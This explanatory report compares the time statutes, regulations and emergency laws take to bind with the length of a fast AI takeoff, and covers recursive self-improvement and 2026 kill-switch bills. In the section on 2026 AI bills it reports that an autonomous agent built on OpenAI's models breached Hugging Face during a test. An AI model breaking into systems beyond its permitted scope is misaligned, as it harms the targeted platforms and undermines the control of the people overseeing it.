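# How fast law can change: ordinary legislation and rulemaking, emergency legal powers, and a fast AI takeoff

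## When a legal change begins to bind, and what a fast takeoff is

A new statute or regulation usually takes months or years to become binding, although some emergency orders bind within hours. Some researchers think artificial intelligence (AI) systems could go from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it within a year, or within weeks. They call this transition a takeoff. Whether governments could still change the law during a takeoff depends on how long it lasts and how long each kind of legal change takes.

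It is hard to say how long a legal change or a fast AI takeoff takes, because a law can be "passed" before anyone has to obey it, and writers on AI use "fast takeoff" for anything from minutes to months.

### The stages of a legal change

In an invented example, the leaders of a legislature decide on 10 January to make AI companies report any theft of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time (each real law or bill sets its own threshold). Drafters finish the bill on 11 March, the legislature passes it on 1 June, and the head of state signs it on 10 June. The Act comes into force on 1 July, and from that day a ministry can hire inspectors and design the reporting form. But one clause delays the reporting duty until 1 July of the following year. If thieves copy a company's model in September of the first year and the company tells no one, it has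 broken no law, even though the Act is already in force.

The ministry gains the power to fine companies six months after the duty begins. The first company it fines goes to court and loses the following June.

| Stage | What it means | Day in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Someone holds the legal power to make the change | 0 |
| Drafting | A complete text exists | 60 |
| Adoption | Those with the power vote for, sign or issue the text | 142 (vote), 151 (signature) |
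| Entry into force | The text becomes part of the law | 172 |
| Application | The duty begins | 537 |
| Enforcement | Officials can penalise disobedience | 721 |
| Survival in court | Judges uphold the measure against a challenge | 900 |

No company has to report anything under the law until 395 days after the vote that passed it.

Legal systems use different words for the middle stages, which is one source of confusion. The Ohio Legislature's glossary entry *Effective Date* defines the term as the date on which a law can first be applied and enforced. The European Union splits that date in two. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, explains in *What do 'enter into force' and 'applicability' mean in the Cover Regulation?* that an EU regulation usually enters into force on the 20th day after publication and has legal effects from then on, but becomes mandatory only on its date of applicability.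 *Article 113* of the EU's AI Act sets several such dates for different duties. US federal regulations can have the same gap. Every final rule needs an effective date, and the agency may list separate compliance dates beside it, according to the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013). In this report, "application date" means the day from which people must obey a duty in a law already in force.

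When a statute doesn't specify when it takes effect, a default rule sets the date, and these defaults vary a good deal. PHLR's *Effective Dates* (2022), a survey of the US states, lists the default as 90 days after enactment in Alaska and 90 days after the legislature adjourns in Arizona. California's default is 1 January of the year after passage, so a law passed in January can take almost a year to take effect, and one passed in September only three or four months. Pennsylvania's default is 60 days, according to the legislative drafting manual in Justia's *Pennsylvania Code*.

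In the United Kingdom a bill generally comes into force on the day of royal assent, the monarch's formal approval. Some Acts instead let ministers set the date later through a commencement order. *What happened to the Easter Act, 1928?*, a University of Lincoln article, describes an extreme delay: Parliament passed an Act in 1928 to fix the date of Easter, but its central provision has never come into effect. Section 2 of the *Easter Act 1928* (1928) requires a commencement order that both Houses approve in draft, and ministers must first consider any official opinion of the churches. In 1946 a member of parliament asked the Home Secretary to arrange the order, but he refused because the Christian churches had reached no general agreement, as Hansard's *HC Deb 16 April 1946 vol 421 c438W* (1946) records. The official copy of section 2 still carried the label "prospective" in May 2023.

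### Time to binding effect

This report compares instruments by their time to binding effect, the number of days from the decision to act until someone has a legal duty to do or stop doing something. It is the total number of days the first five stages take.

Time to binding effect = authority + drafting + adoption + entry into force + application

For the invented Act, this gives 0 + 60 + 91 + 21 + 365 = 537 days. The legislature's work, from decision to signature, takes well under a third of that time.

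The measure starts when officials decide to act, so it leaves out the weeks or years in which they argue about whether a problem exists. It stops when the duty begins, although a company may not take a duty seriously if it carries no penalties, and a court may later strike the duty down. The date also depends on who is bound, since a president can order federal agencies to act the same day without placing any duty on AI companies. For control over AI development, the relevant date is usually when the developer has to comply.

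### Who makes the rules, and who already holds the power

Legislatures make statutes. Agencies make regulations, which US lawyers also call rules, under powers that statutes give them. An EU "regulation" is much closer to a statute and applies directly in every member state. A US president issues executive orders, which are signed instructions to federal agencies that rest on powers the president already has. British ministers make orders under Acts of Parliament, such as commencement orders. Courts decide disputes about all of these. They can set a rule aside or order someone to obey it, but only after somebody sues.

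The first stage probably affects speed the most. US agencies get their authority to regulate from statutes or, in some cases, from a president who delegates existing presidential authority. The Office of the Federal Register notes that an agency may not go beyond what the statute allows. The office's *Document Drafting Handbook* (2018) requires each document that amends federal regulations to cite the authority for the amendment, whether a statute or something such as an executive order or a delegation.

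An official who already holds the needed power skips the first stage. The US Commerce Department, for example, already licenses certain exports, so it can extend the licence requirement to another product without a new law from Congress. An agency that wanted to halt the training of an AI model, but had no statute covering such an order, would have to wait for Congress to pass one. If that statute only empowered the agency to write rules, companies would have no new duty until the agency had also completed its own rulemaking procedure.

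Officials can also read an old statute broadly and act at once. The duty then begins early, but judges can review whether the rule exceeds the agency's authority. If they vacate the rule (set it aside), the agency may have to correct the defects or start again with a new proposal.

### What the delays are for

Much of the waiting time is deliberate. Training slides from FDLP, the federal programme that supplies government documents to libraries, link the 30- to 60-day delay before a US rule takes effect to due process, and link public comment to democratic values. Rules are published for a similar reason. According to a tutorial by the Office of the Federal Register, courts came to treat "secret law" as a violation of due process.

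Comments also catch mistakes. An agency has to reason from the whole record rather than count comments for and against, and persuasive new data or strong criticism can lead it to change the rule or drop it. Suppose a hurried order defines a dangerous AI system by the amount of computing power behind it, and the definition covers a hospital's research cluster but misses a developer who trained a model more efficiently. The hospital would probably point out the problem in an ordinary comment period, but in an emergency it would learn of the problem only once the order already bound it.

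Legislative debate and judicial review guard against abuse as well as error. An official who can stop a company's work overnight can do it to a company that has merely annoyed the government. Courts can check whether a US rule is unconstitutional, exceeds the agency's powers, is arbitrary or was made without a required procedure, but a judgment that comes months later can't restore the time the company lost. Pennsylvania's drafting manual reflects some of this caution by discouraging statutes that take effect immediately.

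### Takeoff and recursive self-improvement

A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Discussions of its speed usually refer to *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, Bostrom's slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, his moderate takeoff months or years, and his fast takeoff minutes to days. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* reports that he expected governments and other institutions to have time to react in a slow takeoff.

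Other writers use different cutoffs. Cotton-Barratt and Ord count a takeoff of months, weeks or days as fast and one of years or decades as slow. LessWrong's *AI takeoff*, an entry on a forum where much of this debate took place, defines a "hard" takeoff as one that lasts minutes, days or months. A takeoff of three months is therefore moderate in Bostrom's terms and fast in Cotton-Barratt and Ord's. The looser usage is more helpful for a comparison with law, so "fast takeoff" here will mean one that lasts days to about a year. If a takeoff lasted only minutes, no official could draft and sign a new order during it, and only duties already in place would apply.

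The most commonly proposed mechanism for a fast takeoff is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which in turn do the same. The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic statement in 1965: "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines" (quoted in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, 2026). According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AI systems might do this by writing better code and designs for their successors (including chips), producing better training data, or dividing the work among many cooperating systems.

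Bostrom's model of the process is a single ratio:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first people supply nearly all the effort. "Crossover" is Bostrom's term for the point at which the system's improvement starts to come mainly from its own actions. *Superintelligence 6* uses Google as an example. If Google made its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spent 0.5% of their working hours on searches, they would save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement would come only about 1.0005 times as fast. This is a feedback loop, but it is very far from crossover.

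Beyond crossover, if optimisation power grows in proportion to the system's intelligence *I*, as *kI*, while recalcitrance stays at a constant *R*, then intelligence improves at the rate (*k*/*R*)*I* and so grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows only linearly. A feedback loop can therefore exist without producing a fast takeoff, and much of the dispute is about how recalcitrance changes as intelligence grows.

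The terms for a fast takeoff are also unsettled. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that some definitions of "recursive self-improvement" would fit almost any technology that has ever contributed to its own improvement. It reserves "intelligence explosion" for the case in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time, which requires growth faster than exponential. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses the same phrase for exponential growth, and finds that researchers disagree about whether to expect it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* defines "recursive self-improvement" broadly enough to include cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. Even an acceleration well short of an explosion could matter for law because, as that paper points out, AI capabilities may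 advance faster relative to society's ability to understand and respond.

### Three windows for comparison

Estimates of how long a takeoff would last differ too widely for a single deadline, so this report uses three windows: two weeks (14 days), three months (about 91 days) and one year (365 days). All three are fast takeoffs in the sense above, though Bostrom's own "fast" category is so short that only the two-week window comes near it. The windows also separate faster legal instruments from slower ones quite well. A 30-day wait after publication is longer than the first window, and Alaska's 90-day default would use up nearly all of the second.

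Comparing an instrument's time to binding effect with the length of a takeoff assumes that officials decide to act on the first day, which is optimistic. If a takeoff lasts three months and officials need six weeks to notice it and agree on a response, about seven weeks remain. A duty that begins on the last day is also of little use, so an instrument that binds just before the takeoff ends is probably too late to help.

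The invented reporting law takes 537 days, far too long for any of the three windows. Even if drafting, voting and signature took no time, the law would still miss the longest window, because 386 of those days come after the signature.

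## How long legislatures take, and how fast they can go

The legislature in the invented example took 151 days to get from a decision to a signature. Real legislatures have done it in one day, yet most bills introduced in the US Congress never become law. The formal steps explain little of the delay and failure, since a determined Congress can complete them in hours. But at nearly every step, someone can stall a bill by not acting on it.

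### The path of a US bill

A bill starts when a member of the House or the Senate introduces it, and the chamber refers it to the committee that covers its subject. Committees receive far more bills than they can examine. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), the committee chair picks the ones that get formal attention. Those bills may get a hearing, where witnesses give their views, and then a markup, where members vote on changes and on whether to send the bill to the full chamber. A bill that gets through markup goes on a calendar, but many bills on the calendar never get a floor vote.

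The House can move fast when its majority leaders want to. Its Rules Committee, where the majority party holds nine of the thirteen seats, writes a "special rule" that limits debate and amendments for one bill. The House debates that rule for about an hour, adopts it by simple majority, and often takes up the bill the same day.

The Senate is slower because a simple majority can't end a debate there. Senators who oppose a bill can filibuster it by continuing to talk, or threatening to. Under the cloture process described in the Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate*, 16 senators sign a motion to end debate, and the Senate usually votes on it on the second day of session afterwards. If 60 senators agree, at most 30 more hours of consideration follow. Opponents can force this process twice, first on the motion to take up the bill and again on the bill itself.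 A cloture motion filed on a Monday could lead to a final vote on Tuesday of the following week at the earliest, assuming the Senate sits every weekday and both 30-hour periods run without a break.

Even the Senate's formal timetable gets shorter when the party leaders agree. If both leaders and seven senators from each side sign the first motion, the Senate can vote on it the next session day and skip the 30 hours that would otherwise follow, according to the Congressional Research Service (2017).

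Both chambers must then pass identical text. Usually the second chamber accepts the first chamber's text. Otherwise they trade amendments or appoint a conference committee to negotiate a compromise, which each chamber must approve without changes. Clerks prepare the official copy, the presiding officers sign it, and Congress presents it to the president, who has 10 days, excluding Sundays, to sign or veto it. Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber.

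Congress normally presents a bill to the president soon after the last vote. For conference reports between 1989 and 2022, the average gap never exceeded 11 days in any year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presenting Measures to the President for Approval* (2022). But no rule sets a maximum, and one bill took 176 days. In 1991 Senate leaders held an unemployment benefits bill for about a week, hoping voters would pressure the president or wavering senators in the meantime.

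### How many bills pass, and how long they take

Congress enacts very few of the bills its members introduce. LegiScan's *US Congress Legislature*, a bill-tracking page, lists 19,315 measures introduced in the 118th Congress (2023–24) and 275 completed, or 1.4%. For the 119th Congress, which began in January 2025, it lists 16,767 introduced and 101 completed by the middle of 2026.

The 118th Congress enacted unusually few laws. Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024) attributed this to party infighting and repeated fights over fiscal deadlines. The ten Congresses before it enacted almost 390 laws each on average, according to Washington State University's *Congress has been historically unproductive. How did we get here?*. Congress also passes many of its laws late in its term. Legis1, a legislative data service, counted 101 laws in the first 534 days of the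 119th Congress, and found that earlier Congresses nearly doubled their totals between that point and the end of their terms.

These percentages are a poor guide to the chances of a bill that congressional leaders badly want. They also leave out proposals that Congress enacts as part of other bills. The American Leadership in AI Act, for instance, combines more than 20 earlier proposals but would count as only one law if Congress passed it.

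The time a bill takes to become law is harder to measure than the share of bills that pass. A bill dies if Congress hasn't enacted it by the end of the two-year term, and its sponsors must then reintroduce it under a new number. Counting from the last introduction can therefore leave out years of earlier attempts.

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which speeds up permits for energy projects and other infrastructure, gives some idea of how long a quick but non-emergency statute takes. Senators introduced it in September 2026. The Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance it on 9 November (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). The Senate passed an amended version by 62 to 33 on 19 November, and the House accepted that version by 249 to 176 on 1 December (Lott, *Trump Gets His Permitting Overhaul As 46 Democrats Cross Over*, 2026).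 President Trump signed it two days later (Neenan, *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*, 2026).

The bill went from introduction to signature in between 64 and 93 days, depending on the day in September. It had the president's support and votes from both parties, and it still took up most or all of a three-month window. Regulators also need to do further work on some of its provisions before anyone has to follow them.

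### The shortcuts

Most bills that reach the House floor go through "suspension of the rules", which allows 40 minutes of debate and no amendments but requires two-thirds of the votes. The Senate's equivalent is unanimous consent. A senator asks the chamber to take up or pass a bill at once, and it does so within minutes unless any senator objects.

The third shortcut is to attach a bill to one that Congress feels it has to pass, such as a funding bill or the annual defence authorisation. Opponents then have to defeat the whole package or get the provision removed. The drawback is that the proposal has to follow the larger bill's schedule, so one ready in February might wait until December for the defence bill.

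Leaders can also reuse a bill that has already passed one chamber. The other chamber may replace its entire text, even with something on a different subject. This is useful to the Senate for tax bills, which the Constitution requires to originate in the House.

### Six laws passed in an emergency

Congress has used all of these devices in a crisis. On 14 September 2001, three days after the attacks on New York and Washington, the Senate voted 98 to 0 and the House 420 to 1 to authorise military force against those responsible. President Bush signed the resolution, Public Law 107-40, on 18 September.

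The USA PATRIOT Act, which widened surveillance powers and tightened controls on money laundering, took longer. House members introduced a first version on 2 October, and each chamber passed its own bill within about ten days. The leaders then merged the two into a new bill, which the House passed under suspension of the rules on 24 October by 357 to 66. The Senate passed it the next day by 98 to 1, and Bush signed it on 26 October.

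The bank rescue of 2008 came close to failing. Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September, and on 20 September the Treasury sent Congress a three-page proposal to spend up to $700 billion on troubled assets. Leaders of both parties negotiated a much longer bill, but the House rejected it on 29 September by 228 to 205. The Dow Jones index fell 777 points that day. The Senate put a revised version, with added tax breaks, into an old House bill about mental health insurance and passed it on 1 October by 74 to 25. The House approved it on 3 October by 263 to 171, and Bush signed it within hours.

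Senate Republicans introduced their economic response to the coronavirus on March 19, 2020. Democrats blocked cloture on March 22 and 23 while the two sides bargained. The Senate passed the CARES Act 96 to 0 on March 25, once more by rewriting an old House bill. The House agreed by voice vote on March 27, and Trump signed the bill that day.

The British Parliament can go faster still, because the government normally has a majority in the House of Commons and controls most of its timetable, and bills face no 60-vote hurdle. Ministers introduced the Coronavirus Bill on 19 March 2020. The Commons took it through all its stages on 23 March, the Lords passed it on 25 March, and it received royal assent the same day. Ministers recalled Parliament from its Easter break to sit on Saturday 12 April 2025 to stop the closure of the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe. Both Houses passed the Steel Industry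 (Special Measures) Act that day, and it became law in the evening.

| Law | Triggering event | First text | Signature or royal assent | Days from event | Days from first text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force authorisation | Attacks, 11 Sept 2001 | 14 Sept | 18 Sept | 7 | 4 |
| USA PATRIOT Act | Attacks, 11 Sept 2001 | 2 Oct | 26 Oct | 45 | 24 |
| Bank rescue | Lehman bankruptcy, 15 Sept 2008 | 20 Sept | 3 Oct | 18 | 13 |
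| CARES Act | WHO declares pandemic, 11 March 2020 | 19 March | 27 March | 16 | 8 |
| Coronavirus Act | WHO declares pandemic, 11 March 2020 | 19 March | 25 March | 14 | 6 |
| Steel Industry Act | Recall of Parliament, 11 April 2025 | 12 April | 12 April | 1 | 0 |

All six fit inside the three-month window, and half of them fit inside two weeks even when counted from the event, but not all of them bound private parties that quickly. The 2001 resolution and the bank rescue mainly gave powers and money to the government. The PATRIOT Act required regulators to write rules on how banks check the identity of new customers, and banks didn't have to comply until 1 October 2003, almost two years after the act was signed. But from the day Trump signed it, the CARES Act barred many landlords from starting evictions for non-payment. The steel law is probably the closest model for an AI emergency. On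 the day Parliament passed it, it gave a minister the power to order a company to keep its furnaces running and made disobedience a crime.

### What made them fast

Each of these laws followed an event that legislators could see and that was clearly urgent. A draft was also ready, or nearly ready. For the Coronavirus Bill, British officials started from a bill they had already drafted for an influenza pandemic. Party leaders also agreed, or came to agree within days.

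The 2008 defeat shows that these conditions can occur separately. Congress had a shock, a text, and a deal among its leaders, but too few ordinary members would vote for the bill. A market crash and additions to the bill changed enough minds over the next four days. Nobody doubted the emergency behind the CARES Act, but it likewise could not pass until the parties settled their differences.

These are all successes, of course, so they can't show how often a shock and a ready text lead to nothing.

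In its 2009 report *Fast-track Legislation*, the House of Lords Constitution Committee worried that haste weakens parliamentary scrutiny, produces worse law and leaves affected people little chance to comment. It wanted ministers to justify each request for speed, and it favoured a presumption that fast-tracked laws expire unless Parliament renews them. American critics made a similar complaint about the 2026 permitting law, although it was not an emergency measure. The campaign group Our Revolution objected that the bill had skipped the usual Senate committee hearings and markup, according to Common Dreams' *'Death Sentence for Our Planet'* (2026). Lott reported that Representative Clay Higgins, a Republican, couldn't get a vote on his amendment to limit companies' use of government power to seize land.

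The usual reply is that delay also harms people, and that a legislature can correct a hurried law later. The Lords committee itself accepted that some events justify speed. The Coronavirus Act addressed part of the criticism, since most of its temporary powers lapsed after two years and the Commons had to vote every six months on whether to keep them.

Later correction doesn't always happen, though. Congress set several of the PATRIOT Act's surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, then made most of them permanent in 2006. The 2001 authorisation to use military force had no expiry date, and presidents relied on it for more than two decades. An expiry clause at least forces a vote, and it seems a simple precaution for any AI law passed in a week.

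### The AI bills of 2026

Congress had a chance to legislate quickly on AI in the second half of 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, on 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that the bill was still in committee on 26 November, 126 days after it was introduced. If the bill passed, the department would then have 90 days to write the rules to implement it.

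The text also might not have covered the Hugging Face breach. It applies to systems that companies offer to others and to incidents outside structured testing, but the breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI hadn't released. A committee would have a good chance of catching this gap in an ordinary markup, while a Congress in a hurry might not.

Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing the leaders for a vote on their bill to test advanced AI (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on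 the Hawley and Sanders bills or on the one Kennedy was about to introduce.

On 16 September, Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, tried the fastest route by asking for unanimous consent to advance his AI Emergency Button Act. The bill would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch. The companies, not the government, would decide when to use it. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected, so the request failed.

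Anews reported the exchange that followed, which repeated much of the older argument about fast-track laws. Paul thought the mandate was too open-ended and might cover search engines and medical software. He asked, "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" He instead proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI and possible safeguards. Kennedy refused because he thought another study could delay action further.

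The episode is weak evidence of how many senators supported the bill, because the Senate never voted on it. Kennedy could still have sought a committee markup or 60 votes for cloture, but he didn't expect much from a slower route. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that an AI bill would certainly be impossible before the November midterms and probably impossible in the weeks after.

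The leadership was the main obstacle. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax". John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was working on a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar but didn't know whether it would gain support, and his deputy, John Barrasso, saw no proposal close to a vote. Several senators said that their party's policy lunch that week hadn't discussed AI regulation in any depth.

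In September 2026 Congress had several legislative texts and at least one public incident, but no agreement among the people who control the floor. That could change quickly after a worse incident, as it did in 2008. But in 2008 legislators could watch the stock market fall within minutes of the House vote, whereas if AI research sped up sharply inside one company, they might not find out for weeks, and they might then disagree about what it meant. Two recent steps could shorten that delay a little. House Democratic committee leaders asked five frontier AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to the National Law Review, though the request was not legally binding. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that a new cross-party AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House plans to act as a rapid-response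 group when AI systems malfunction.

### The lame-duck session and the next Congress

By early December 2026 Congress had still passed no statute on the safety of frontier models. Some members hoped to use the lame-duck session, the period between the November election and 3 January when the old Congress keeps sitting. Lieu wanted his kill switch bill passed then. House Republicans hoped to approve an AI bill backed by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, before the Democrats took over, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). That bill would create a federal centre for AI standards with $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029.

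Obernolte had also written the FRONTIER Act, the best-known bipartisan proposal on frontier AI, with the Democrat Lori Trahan. It would require AI developers to report incidents and undergo independent audits, but many Democrats disliked that it would also override some state AI laws. In November, with weeks of the session left, Trahan was reworking it so that stricter state laws would survive. She published a summary of her version on 19 November but not the text, and Lau and colleagues noted that Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes.

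Export controls on AI chips were much closer to becoming law, because they could be attached to a must-pass bill, the annual defence bill. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the versions that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had already passed. In early December, the last committee chair whose approval was needed agreed to attach three bills that restrict sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland). Here, too, a text was ready when a visible shock added momentum, in this case a scandal over the ties of Nvidia's chief executive to a suspected Chinese spy.

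Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but individual provisions can still be dropped. Nvidia and the White House got a similar chip measure removed from the previous year's bill. Some of the new duties would also start well after signing. One of the three bills directs the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported chips, and another has US officials negotiate with allies before imposing controls on foreign companies. A temporary funding bill offered a second way to pass the measures, since government funding was due to run out after 11 December, as The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026) reported.

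Any bill that hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 has to start again. The Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for the Republicans, and 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate. They will choose the committee chairs and decide what reaches the floor, which removes one of the obstacles of 2026. But the National Law Review expected gridlock on much of the agenda, partly because Democrats disagree among themselves about licensing and liability. It thought comprehensive legislation might not pass unless a major AI incident occurred.

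Trump also keeps his veto until January 2029. If every Democrat voted for a frontier AI law, its supporters would still need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster. To override a veto with every member voting, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republicans in the House.

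## Notice-and-comment rulemaking step by step

When a US statute leaves detailed duties to an agency, the agency normally writes them through notice-and-comment rulemaking, which Congress set out in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments, answers them and publishes a final rule. Agencies published more than 27,000 rules between January 2013 and January 2025, according to *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. About 4% were "major", a legal category for rules with large economic effects.

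### From a statute to a binding duty

Suppose a new Act requires the Commerce Department to set safety tests for frontier models. The department wants developers to check, before each release, whether a model can break into computer networks without human help.

The department's staff first write the rule and a preamble that explains it. ASPE's *Executive Order #12866*, a government copy of an order President Clinton signed in 1993, sets out the analysis they must do. They must compare the rule's costs and benefits with those of the alternatives, including no regulation at all. If the rule would affect the economy by $100 million a year or more, they must also quantify those costs and benefits as far as they can. The value of preventing a rare but very damaging attack is harder to estimate than the price of a test, and the department's critics would probably challenge that estimate first.

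Two statutes add to the work. The Regulatory Flexibility Act makes agencies examine a rule's effect on small organisations, and the Paperwork Reduction Act makes them get White House approval before they demand new information from the public. Officials told Congress's auditors for GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) that complying with these older laws generally took more resources than meeting the requirements the White House had added since 2003.

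The draft then goes to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office that reviews significant rules and circulates them to other departments. OIRA has up to 90 days to finish its review. The White House budget director can add 30 more, and the head of the agency writing the rule can ask for a longer extension. The review often changes the rule. In GAO's 2009 sample, it led to changes in 10 of 12 rules. One of these, on dietary supplements, was changed to require manufacturers to keep reserve samples for two years instead of three.

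Next, the department publishes the proposal and invites comments. The Administrative Procedure Act requires it to let people send in written views but sets no minimum number of days (National Archives, *Administrative Procedure Act*). Under Clinton's order, the comment period should be at least 60 days "in most cases", and President Obama's 2011 order repeats the figure as a general rule (Federal Register (2011)). An order that implemented the North American Free Trade Agreement set a 75-day minimum for some technical regulations, according to ACUS's *Rulemaking Requirements from the Executive Office of the President*, though a new agreement replaced that one in 2020. In 2019 the federal appeals court in Washington said that 30 days is generally the shortest adequate period for a substantial rule change.

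After the comment period closes, the department has to consider the comments and either change the rule or explain why it didn't. The statute requires only a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose, but courts expect a reasoned answer to every significant objection, so the explanation can run to hundreds of pages. If the department changes the rule so much that nobody could have foreseen the result from the proposal, it may have to publish a new proposal and take comments again.

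OIRA then reviews the final version. It has another 90 days, or 45 if it has already seen the supporting information and nothing important has changed.

The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires at least 30 days between a final rule's publication and its effective date. For major rules, the Congressional Review Act requires 60 days, counted from publication or from the day Congress receives the rule, whichever is later. The definition of a major rule in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Congressional Review of Agency Rulemaking* (2016) includes rules that significantly harm innovation or American companies' ability to compete abroad, as well as those that meet the $100 million threshold. A rule that delayed the release of frontier models could therefore be major even if the tests it required cost little.

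The 60 days give Congress time to pass a resolution canceling the rule. If either chamber rejects the resolution, the extra delay ends at once. The president can also end it by finding, in an executive order, that the rule is necessary for national security or because of an emergency. The ordinary 30-day wait still applies in either case, but the good cause exception, which lets an agency skip prior comment, can remove both delays.

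### The shortest lawful schedule

These statutes set a fixed minimum only for the final wait, and the courts in effect add about 30 days for comments. White House review has maximum lengths but no minimum, and the executive order behind it gives outsiders no right to sue if the White House ignores the order. A president who wanted a rule quickly could therefore cut the review to a day.

The table below applies this to the invented testing rule, which is major, assuming Congress has already granted the power. The middle column is a guess at what a very determined department could manage. The last column keeps the same drafting speed but uses the review and comment periods in Clinton's order.

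| Step | Legal minimum (days) | Hurried schedule (days) | Standard periods (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting and cost-benefit analysis | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| First White House review | 0 | 14 | 90 |
| Preparing the proposal for print | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Comment period | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Answering comments | 0 | 21 | 21 |
| Second White House review | 0 | 7 | 45 |
| Preparing the final rule for print | 0 | 3 | 3 |
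| Delay before a major rule takes effect | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| **Time to binding effect** | **90** | **168** | **312** |

The first column assumes that drafting takes no time, so any real rule would take longer. Even so, the two compulsory waits alone use up 90 of the 91 days in a three-month takeoff. If the president declared the rule an emergency measure, the final delay would fall to 30 days and the hurried schedule to 138 days, which is still longer than the takeoff.

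On the hurried schedule, a department would publish its final rule on day 108, too late for the 90-day deadline in the AI Kill Switch Act. The Department of Homeland Security would have to work even faster, miss the deadline, or find a lawful way to skip the comment period.

The schedule assumes that the White House approves any reporting forms during its normal review, that companies get no extra time to comply, and that no judge blocks the rule. Three weeks is also very little time to answer comments from an industry with a lot of money at stake. If the department skimped on its answers, it would give the companies' lawyers an argument for setting the rule aside.

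### How long it takes in practice

In practice, rules take much longer. A 2009 GAO report examined 16 significant rules completed between January 2006 and May 2008. GAO chose them at random, two from each of eight offices across the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Department of Transportation and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It warned that the sample didn't represent all agencies or all rules.

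*Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* (2016), by the consumer group Public Citizen, used a larger source, more than 20 years of data from the Unified Agenda, where agencies list the rules they are working on. It reported the average time for "economically significant" rules, roughly the same group as major rules. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also measured from a rule's first appearance in the Unified Agenda, but reported the median time.

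| Count | Rules | Starting point | Time to publication of final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | 16, completed 2006–08 | Agency's estimate of when work began | Average just over 4 years; range about 1 to nearly 14 |
| GAO | The same 16 | Publication of the proposal | About 6 months to nearly 5 years |
| Public Citizen | Economically significant rules, over 20 years of data | First listing in the agenda | Average 2.4 years |
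| Cato Institute | 361 major rules, 2005–14 | First listing in the agenda | Median 401 days |

Part of the gap comes from where the count starts. For most of the rules in GAO's sample, writing the proposal took at least as long as everything after it. Agency staff told the auditors that they sometimes work on an issue for years before a rulemaking officially begins. A rule can appear in the agenda well after that early work, though some appear before anyone has done much.

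But Public Citizen and Cato measured from the same starting point and still got very different results, probably mainly because Public Citizen used an average and Cato used a median. If five rules take one, one, one, two and ten years, the median is one year and the average is three. Cato's data were similarly skewed, with 46% of the rules taking less than a year and 40 of the 361 taking more than five. Cato also included 22 rules that agencies had issued without a proposal. Excluding them raises its median to 440 days.

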